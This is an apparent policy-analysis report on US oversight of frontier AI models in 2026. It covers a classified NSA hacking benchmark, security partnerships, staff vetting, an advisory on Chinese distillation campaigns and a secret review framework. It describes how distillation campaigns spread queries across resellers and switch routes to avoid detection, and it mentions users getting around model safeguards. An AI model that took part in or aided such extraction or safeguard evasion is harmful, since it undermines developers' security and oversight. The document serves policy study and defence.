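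A contract can now also affect what a developer tells Congress. An executive order of 20 November 2026 directs federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must withhold any communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege. Officials could therefore tell a developer that sells to the Pentagon not to show a congressional committee what it wrote to the department about its model.

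## The June 2026 US directives and the classified benchmark

President Trump signed two directives on frontier AI in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, set up a classified benchmark for the hacking ability of AI models and let the director of the NSA decide which models pass it. NSPM-11, of 5 June, replaced the 2024 memorandum. It set rules for vendors and directed national security agencies to help willing developers protect their work.

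### The Mythos episode

When Trump returned to office, observers expected CAISI to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing became urgent again in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) puts the number of such flaws in the thousands. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a preview to about 150 defenders, hoping they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

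*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of their models shortly before the release. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement and described the model's abilities as a "step function change". OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also had sophisticated hacking capabilities, so the problem extended beyond one company.

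On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had heard from the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no agency had confirmed this. If Warner's account is accurate, Rudd was presumably describing an authorised test. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays reports that the NSA has used Mythos to probe the defences of American military networks.

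Trump rejected an earlier version of the order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, because he thought it might slow American companies. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, an earlier outline gave the government 90 days with a model before release. The final order allows up to 30. David Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

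### One model under Order 14409

Suppose a developer is training a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. The developer plans to offer it to banks and security firms first and to the public some months later.

Section 3 of the order lets the developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, but the order does not name an office to ask. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had until 1 August to design the benchmark and the terms for developers. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose the result.

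Officials then run the model on the benchmark. The order requires only that the benchmark measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The tasks might include finding an unknown flaw in a program, turning the flaw into a working attack, or crossing a simulated network to reach a protected file. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but explains that officials would keep the tasks secret because adversaries could use them to work out which exploits the government can detect. The order does not specify whether the model moves to a government network for the test. If it stays on the developer's servers, the developer could see the tasks.

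The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The White House text is loosely drafted on this point: officials are to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and the NSA's director is to make "such a determination". Read strictly, that covers only the threshold, but most commentators think it also covers the decision on each model.

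The developer might receive a full report of the result, only a yes or no, or nothing. Officials are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to be the NSA's director in a letter released by his office (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the score is classified, ordinarily only employees with clearances could see it.

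If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. In this example, the period ends when the banks and security firms get the model, months before the public does, although news reports described it as 30 days before public release. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so they can find their own weaknesses.

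The developer does not have to wait for a result before releasing the model, or withhold the model if the result is bad. Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that limit applies only to section 3, and officials have other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreigners, including its own foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* reports that officials acted after learning that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. The department allowed selected partners to regain access on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June.

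The order also does little to cover models that a developer does not release. The institute estimates that the best in-house models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it never applies to a model without one. The words "under development" might cover such a model, but the order does not specify at what stage the government would get to test it. The institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company led by a co-founder of OpenAI, which has never released a model and whose work the government cannot see at all.

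It offers three remedies. Officials could interpret the order to give agencies access as soon as an in-house model matches or beats the developer's previous best. The president could make that access compulsory, or developers could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their in-house models' abilities and the computing power they devote to them. Regular reports would probably be the easiest to arrange, but officials would have another company account to check.

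### NSPM-11's partnerships and reserve of experts

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies". The NSA works through its AI Security Center. The purpose is to secure the most advanced American AI, and the one threat the section names is "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the White House text, the partnerships may include:

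- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint exercises that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and digital security for data centres;
- technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

Officials must develop partnerships, but every item on the list is optional. The section does not guarantee clearances for the employees who would need them to read secret warnings, or specify what a company must give in return or who would share intelligence with whom. Still, the list puts into a public directive the kind of help that Biden's White House promised in a fact sheet but left out of the public text of its memorandum.

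Section 5(b) gave the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, the same 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would be "non-governmental AI talent" who help with national security problems as needed. If the government cleared them in advance, it could consult them on a secret finding within days instead of waiting months for clearances. The text does not mention clearances or specify whether a developer's employees could join. Those employees would know the most about frontier models, but they might be advising the government on their own employer or its rivals.

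Like Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Biden's annex was issued with his memorandum, but Trump's was due within 90 days, by 3 September, so even developers with clearances could not have known the whole policy in June.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in a single sentence. The public texts of the two new directives compare with it as follows:

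| | 2024 memorandum | June 2026 directives |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' contact in government | The AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | No single office |
| Tests of hacking ability | Unclassified at the institute, classified at the NSA | A classified benchmark, with the decision left to the NSA's director |
| Nuclear, chemical and biological tests | Ordered, with deadlines | Not mentioned |
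| Tests of models acting maliciously on their own | Assigned to the institute | Not mentioned |
| Results for the developer | Required for the institute's own tests | "As appropriate" |
| Yearly summaries of test results for the president | Required | Not mentioned |
| Threat intelligence for developers | No explicit order | Listed as an option |

Testing remained voluntary, and the new benchmark may well draw on the classified cyber test that Biden had told the NSA to build. The main change is that the NSA's director now decides what the agency's findings mean. Those findings used to go to a civilian institute that spoke to developers on behalf of the whole government.

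The Commerce Department lost the most. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role, and NSPM-11 is not addressed to the department and does not mention it. But CAISI kept its agreements with developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thought the new scheme might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The department's export controls also gave it a large part in AI policy within days of the directives.

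Agencies can still test models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, though the directives don't mention such tests. The 2024 agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments is still in force, and the nuclear weapons laboratories have the staff and secure computers to do the work. But no public presidential directive now sets deadlines for those tests or requires anyone to report the results to the president. Horizon points out that officials built the current arrangements around hacking because Mythos's hacking ability alarmed them. Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many experts doubt it. A model that was dangerous in a virology laboratory but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

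### An intelligence agency or a civilian evaluator

Few people dispute the NSA's expertise. It has some of the government's best technical staff, and its analysts know from secret sources which weaknesses foreign hackers exploit. They can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real military network. The other two agencies running the scheme were poorly placed to build the benchmark. According to Horizon, the Treasury had not been a major leader on AI policy before Mythos, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director.

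The objections are mostly about secrecy, and critics found more grounds for them in the weeks after the order. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Hickok saw the pause as a sign that the secrecy of the benchmark was spreading to civilian work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department had taken down, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST still did some testing, and in July it opened a platform that grades models in selected areas with exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

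The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to every model and intended to use that access. Defense One relays reporting that the agency has been evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A lower threshold would give the agency more models to try. If a model found a flaw in software that both Americans and their adversaries use, the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, while everyone else would want it fixed. The order partly accounts for this conflict by letting developers set conditions on how the government uses a model and by creating a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to get flaws confirmed and fixed.

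OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, sets out the main alternative. It asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

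OpenAI would also benefit from its plan, which would override state laws on the same risks. An evaluator that cannot withhold approval is also easier for a company to accept than a regulator. Even so, a compulsory test goes further than anything in Trump's order, and it would cover more than hacking, with particular attention to AI systems that speed up AI research. One weakness is that the public would learn the findings from the developer. Readers could check that account only if CAISI had its own right to publish.

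OpenAI wants CAISI to draw on the NSA's knowledge. Its plan has national security agencies lend CAISI staff and secret data, and gives CAISI access to classified computers. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The disagreement is over who makes the decision and who may publish it. Senator Budd, who praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI keep testing alongside the agency and publish as much as possible. His reason was that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

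### Challenging a secret decision

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected on the day of the order that a developer could neither see nor contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test them as any customer could. But the agency needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so a company can avoid the label by declining the program, at least until release.

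A developer that takes part may have good reason to question the result. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model is covered if it solves 60. A model that solves 57 percent of such tasks on average would still reach 60 about three times in ten by luck, assuming success on one task doesn't affect success on another. Faults in the supplied version, like those in the o1 tests, could also lower a score. A developer that saw the score and the failed tasks could spot either problem and ask for another run. Without that information, it could only object in general terms.

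The order gives the developer no formal appeal. Under Section 5(c), it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and judges generally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, which the label alone does not. If officials used the label to justify an export restriction or the loss of a contract, the developer could challenge that measure, though judges might defer to the government, as the Washington majority did in Anthropic's case.

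Ropes & Gray, a law firm advising companies on the order, warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. It also notes that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Foreign developers' own governments may not want them to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. For an American company, the best time to bargain is probably before it hands over the model. It could ask for its score, a briefing for cleared staff and a second run if something goes wrong in the first.

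Several critics want to keep the benchmark secret but open up other parts of the process. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. They would still have no way to dispute the outcome.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, while cleared officials keep the final say. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. They depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which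 includes the NSA, but that need not stop them from criticising the agency. Carnegie Mellon researchers working for the department found that the NSA's secret data had added little to a 2011 scheme for protecting contractors.

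## Threat intelligence and staff vetting at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Developers want the government to warn them about foreign spies and help them decide which of their own staff to trust. Intelligence agencies are well placed to do both, since they may learn before an employer does that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) notes that the agency seemed to be responding to reports that it was holding back codebreaking research, so it had a reason to stress how much it helps.

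### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In March 2025 both companies sent the White House proposals for its coming AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) asked for "classified and unclassified communication channels" with the intelligence agencies, similar to the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) through which banks, power companies and other industries exchange warnings. The agencies would report what they knew about hackers, and the companies would report foreigners misusing their models. Anthropic also asked officials to speed up security clearances for industry staff.

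Its case for public help rested partly on export controls. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, but a finished model already contains the results of the computing power used to train it. A rival that stole one frontier model would gain much of what the controls were meant to deny it.

OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane, proposed in the company's submission that developers voluntarily keep the government informed through a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department (Lehane, 2025). In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state AI laws, of which legislators had already proposed 781 that year. A developer that didn't take part might get fewer warnings, although the theft of its model could do the country just as much harm.

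Lehane also asked for faster facility clearances, which he wrote could take a year or longer. He asked in a chapter on selling AI to the government, because OpenAI needed the clearance to build custom models for national security agencies. The same clearance helps a company read warnings and win contracts, so it is hard to tell from a request which the company values more.

### The information-sharing centre

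The Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office to set up an AI-ISAC. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. But the centre was meant to spread AI security warnings across critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, a much broader audience than the few developers Anthropic had in mind. That breadth makes secret material harder to share. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the centre would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular industry.

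The information technology industry already has an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), IT-ISAC, which argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres could handle this work. IT-ISAC has an interest in saying so, but RAND researchers also saw a risk of building a new body that nobody would use. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found many government sharing schemes that companies had largely ignored. They cite a survey of IT staff whose organisations use threat intelligence, in which only 17 percent named an ISAC or similar body as their main source. They suggested first asking developers what they needed, and perhaps starting with a special group inside IT-ISAC.

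In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, said the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center does not seem to have opened since. In July, the White House announced a different group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). By November, the White House was also promoting an AI task force on cybersecurity. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts thought the task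 force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

The government also depends on companies for warnings. Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that on 8 December the White House was pressing regulators to encourage voluntary sharing because it feared it knew too little about growing threats. He added that the problem could get worse if a key law expired. That law is probably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share threat data. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to clarify that it covers AI developers and AI-specific weaknesses.

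### How a secret report becomes usable

An agency that learns of a campaign against AI companies can brief cleared staff, write a declassified extract or tell everyone. The extract is called a tearline, because it traditionally sat below a line on the page where a reader could tear it off and pass it on. For a campaign to copy American models, the choices might look like this:

| Form | Who can use it | What it might contain | Main drawback |
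|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared briefing | A few employees, in a secure room | How the agency knows, who directs the campaign and how sure analysts are | Those employees cannot explain it to most of the people who run the defences |
| Tearline | The company's security team | Network addresses, payment methods and patterns of use to look for | The team cannot judge the evidence |
| Public advisory | Anyone, including the people behind the campaign | Names, general methods and advice | The culprits learn what defenders have noticed |

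Mitch and colleagues describe how a tearline about fraudulent emails sent to AI companies could lead to an exchange:

1. An intelligence agency writes the tearline and sends it to one lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the companies' security teams.
3. Each team searches its own systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the findings to the intelligence agencies.
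5. Companies that found traces of the campaign receive more details.

An agency that monitors the hackers may know which companies they tried to break into, so it can compare that with the companies' reports. But it still relies on each company to search properly for intrusions and disclose what it finds.

An industry expert told the RAND researchers that the government shares too much technical data that companies can often get for themselves. The expert wanted more assessments of which states were targeting AI companies and how seriously, because executives need them to decide how much to spend on security. The Pentagon's 2011 pilot had a similar problem, since its secret signatures mostly duplicated what contractors already knew. Assessments of a foreign state's intentions often depend on its most closely guarded communications, so the information executives want may also be the hardest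 to put in a tearline. This supports clearing a few senior people more than it supports clearing whole security teams.

Agencies can also use secret knowledge to help companies without sharing it. Government testers can attack a company's network with methods they have seen foreign services use, then tell the company which defences failed. CISA's testers once spent eight months attacking a federal agency in this way, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. A developer might refuse such a test because officials would learn about its security first hand, and the findings could lead to closer regulation.

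### The advisory on distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. A customer can do this without a break-in by asking the stronger model millions of questions and keeping the answers. American developers forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models, and the main ones do not offer their services in China.

AI companies warned before the government did that rivals appeared to be training on their models' outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of the same practice, saying it had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

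On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a public advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

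The advisory describes a campaign spread across many suppliers so that no single supplier would notice it. The Chinese companies bought access through cloud providers, services that hide a customer's details and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The Chinese companies also checked the answers for signs that the American company had tampered with them.

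The agencies gave American developers three pieces of advice:

- Look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected accounts, so that they are less useful for training.
- Compare records with other developers, cloud providers and resellers.

An engineer could start on the first of these the same day, without a clearance. The second could harm innocent customers, because a firm that only looks suspicious would unknowingly pay for worse answers. A government can help most with the third, since each developer sees only the requests that reach its own models.

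Publishing the warning was probably the right choice, because it reached small developers and resellers that have no cleared staff, and Anthropic had already disclosed much of the method. But the six companies could also read it and adapt, for example by increasing their use of new accounts more slowly.

The advisory is weaker as independent confirmation of the developers' reports, because much of its evidence may have come from the developers, whose servers record the accounts and questions. The agencies do not separate what companies told them from what they found themselves. Their judgement about the Chinese government is the part a company could least easily have supplied, but the advisory's attribution section does not explain the basis for it.

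The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while DeepSeek had first released both of its own models by January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, or may have given the wrong dates. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. None of this disproves the main accusation. A cleared employee could ask the agencies about these details, but other readers have only the public text.

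### Who moves between the two sides

Developers do not publish how many employees hold clearances. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which requires several cleared managers, and OpenAI has offered cleared researchers to the national laboratories. Both have advertised engineering jobs that involve working with government customers and require an active Top Secret clearance.

Former officials are easier to count, at least at senior levels. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Several better-known people have worked on both sides:

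| Person | Government role | Company role |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA until February 2024 | Member of OpenAI's board since June 2024 |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, for nearly 24 years | OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA, twice | Member of Anthropic's national security advisory council |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
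| Kevin Weil | Army Reserve officer since June 2025 | OpenAI's chief product officer when he was commissioned |
| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI for four days in 2026 | Earlier a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |

An official's clearance becomes inactive when they leave government, though an agency can often restore it within two years without a full new investigation. The people in the table may therefore know a good deal about classified work but have no right to see new classified information.

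Weil was one of four technology executives whom the Army made part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. The others were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. Army officers normally need at least a Secret clearance, so the appointments were a way to give senior industry figures access to classified information without a contract with their employers. The Army said it would keep them off projects involving their companies and bar them from passing information back. Such rules can keep an officer from voting on a contract, but the executives would still know the Army's concerns when they worked for their companies.

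These moves bring expertise to AI companies. Someone who spent decades catching spies knows how a foreign intelligence service approaches a target, which most AI engineers do not. A former NSA director can tell a board whether a warning is routine or alarming. The government gains even more from hiring from AI companies, because an official who has trained frontier models can spot an evasive answer from a developer. Such hiring would reduce the government's dependence on company accounts more directly than most secret briefings would.

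The same moves bring the two sides closer in ways outsiders cannot easily follow. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board four months after leaving the agency that now decides which models count as covered frontier models. Kelly went to a company whose models her institute had tested. No public evidence shows that either acted improperly, but an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it. Former colleagues can also settle matters by phone, leaving no record for a congressional committee to request.

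Hiring intelligence veterans to watch employees could reduce what the public learns about safety disputes inside AI companies, much of which has come from staff who spoke out. A team that looks for people passing secrets to China may also find those talking to reporters or legislators, and employees who know this may keep quiet.

### Government help with vetting

Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its staff. Employers can check an applicant's degree and past jobs but cannot search an intelligence agency's files for the applicant's name.

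NSPM-11 lists help with vetting among the things agencies may offer developers, without specifying how it would work. Mitch and colleagues had already set out three options in 2025:

- The government could extend ordinary clearances to people in sensitive jobs even if they do no classified work. This would bring a full investigation and continuous checks, but only for US citizens.
- It could run part of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, and share the risks it found with the company. That could cover foreigners, but officials would need new legal powers.
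- It could check names against security databases and return only a pass or a fail.

The United States has used name checks for port workers and, until 2023, for staff at dangerous chemical plants. The checks at chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Name checks are quick, but they catch only people the government already suspects. They miss an employee who is careless or needs money, and they can flag an innocent person because a record is out of date.

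Most of the leading developers are based in California, where privacy law complicates staff vetting. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive file and send the company only a recommendation.

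In that arrangement the company would have to rely on the government's account when deciding whether to refuse someone a job, without seeing the evidence, and the applicant might never learn what the file contained. A developer that wanted government contracts would find it hard to ignore a negative recommendation. Officials could reduce the risk of mistakes by letting a second, cleared reviewer hear appeals, as the government already does for people it refuses a clearance.

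### The letter of 12 June and foreign staff

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department put Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls by letter, showing how quickly officials could shut foreign employees out of their own company's work. Anthropic cut off its foreign staff and suspended both models for all users because it could not sort them by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation, but it could send a similar letter about another model.

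Removing Anthropic's foreign engineers did nothing to fix the weak safeguards that had prompted the letter, and may have taken away some of the people who could fix them. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information, a technology news site, that even before the letter, officials had considered barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models. The officials left the idea out of the June executive order after companies objected.

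A general ban could affect a large share of the field. CSET estimated that in July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would exclude a smaller share, because that figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Export rules also do not treat permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons. Clearance rules are stricter, so a permanent resident could keep using a controlled model but could not read a secret warning about someone trying to steal it. Developers do not publish figures for their staff.

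The case for restrictions rests on what an insider can do. An employee with access to the weights does not have to get past the defences that stop hackers, and a foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives who still live in that country. Companies' internal models are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, so a foreign employee could obtain controlled technical information just by asking one a question.

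Opponents of a ban answer that it would send researchers to rivals, above all China, which recruits AI scientists abroad. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. A spy may be an American citizen, and one who applies under a false identity can invent a passport along with the rest. Khawam and Schnabel propose scaling the checks to the harm a person could do:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
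| Unreleased models, or tests for hacking and weapons knowledge | Travel, foreign contacts and financial ties |
| Ability to move raw weights or switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring, much like a clearance |

They would also have companies record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a log of opened files would not show information that a model produced on request. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long used similar plans to employ foreigners near controlled technology. This seems a better answer to theft than a ban, because it scrutinises most closely the few people who could do the most damage, including Americans.

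American arms export rules set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and a developer cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will count as controlled weapons data. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect that companies would have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw out such answers, however well those employees did in vetting.

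## The unpublished review framework and scrutiny by Congress and the public, August to November 2026

The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 sets the terms on which the government may test developers' most capable models before release. Officials finished it by 1 August, went through it with invited companies on 4 August and decided to keep it private. Senators and advocacy groups have since sought the text, and a lawsuit has been filed to obtain it. The White House had apparently not published it by early December, when Axios reported that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several AI models.

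### What the companies saw

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* says the White House accepted one of their requests, which was to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. In these tests, a developer gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results, so some people might use a new version before officials have reviewed it.

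Meta and Nvidia also attended the August meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology noted that the White House had announced no agreements and no participant had publicly described one. Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director still did not name the participating companies, according to Defense One.

The fullest description of the text comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They described these terms:

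- A covered frontier model is a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private. It must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework clearly defines neither term.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
- During the 30-day review, only a limited number of employees may use the model. It stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
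- Officials from several offices take part in the review.

The June order had defined covered models by their hacking ability alone. The phrase "national security risks" is broader and could include help with biological weapons, though nobody briefed on the text reported that it did. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers get, which avoids faults like those in the early version of o1. But they would see it late, perhaps after the developer had used it in-house for months.

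Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds, since a developer cannot recall one after release. It may be easier to justify politically, because many American companies build on open models and Nvidia's chief executive had just argued for them in Washington. The exclusion may not last, since the Daily Signal published *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) the day after the meeting.

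### Small developers and trusted partners

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally not part of these conversations. Most of them have no model that would qualify today, but a company that trains a strong closed model next year would have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to submit it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies in this position would stay out. If they did, the government would not review models from the developers it knows least about.

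Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the related complaint that only the big companies have read the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to edit the framework, which their future rivals can't read. Officials had a good reason to consult these three first, since the framework applies most obviously to their models, and a White House official told Politico that the administration was talking to many more companies.

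Similar uncertainty surrounds the "trusted partners", the organisations that get a covered model before the public does. A bank on the list can use the model to find security flaws in its software weeks before criminals have anything comparable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In August nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

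*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes government records of 28 messages that officials sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted, so a developer's existing customers probably had the best chance of being cleared. The first message went out five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were choosing who could use restricted models while they were still writing the rules. The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again the day after that message.

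### Objections and the administration's reasons

The administration's defenders said the document was being kept secret for national security reasons and because it was still changing. When a reporter pointed out that parts of it were unclassified, a White House official replied that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, the think tank whose head had criticised the June order, accepted the first reason only for the benchmark. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," he told The Daily Signal. Foreign spies could learn from the benchmark's tasks, but it is much harder to see how they would benefit from knowing which official decides, how long the decision takes or whether a developer can ask for a second test. The second reason is also weak, because agencies often publish drafts and then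 revise them.

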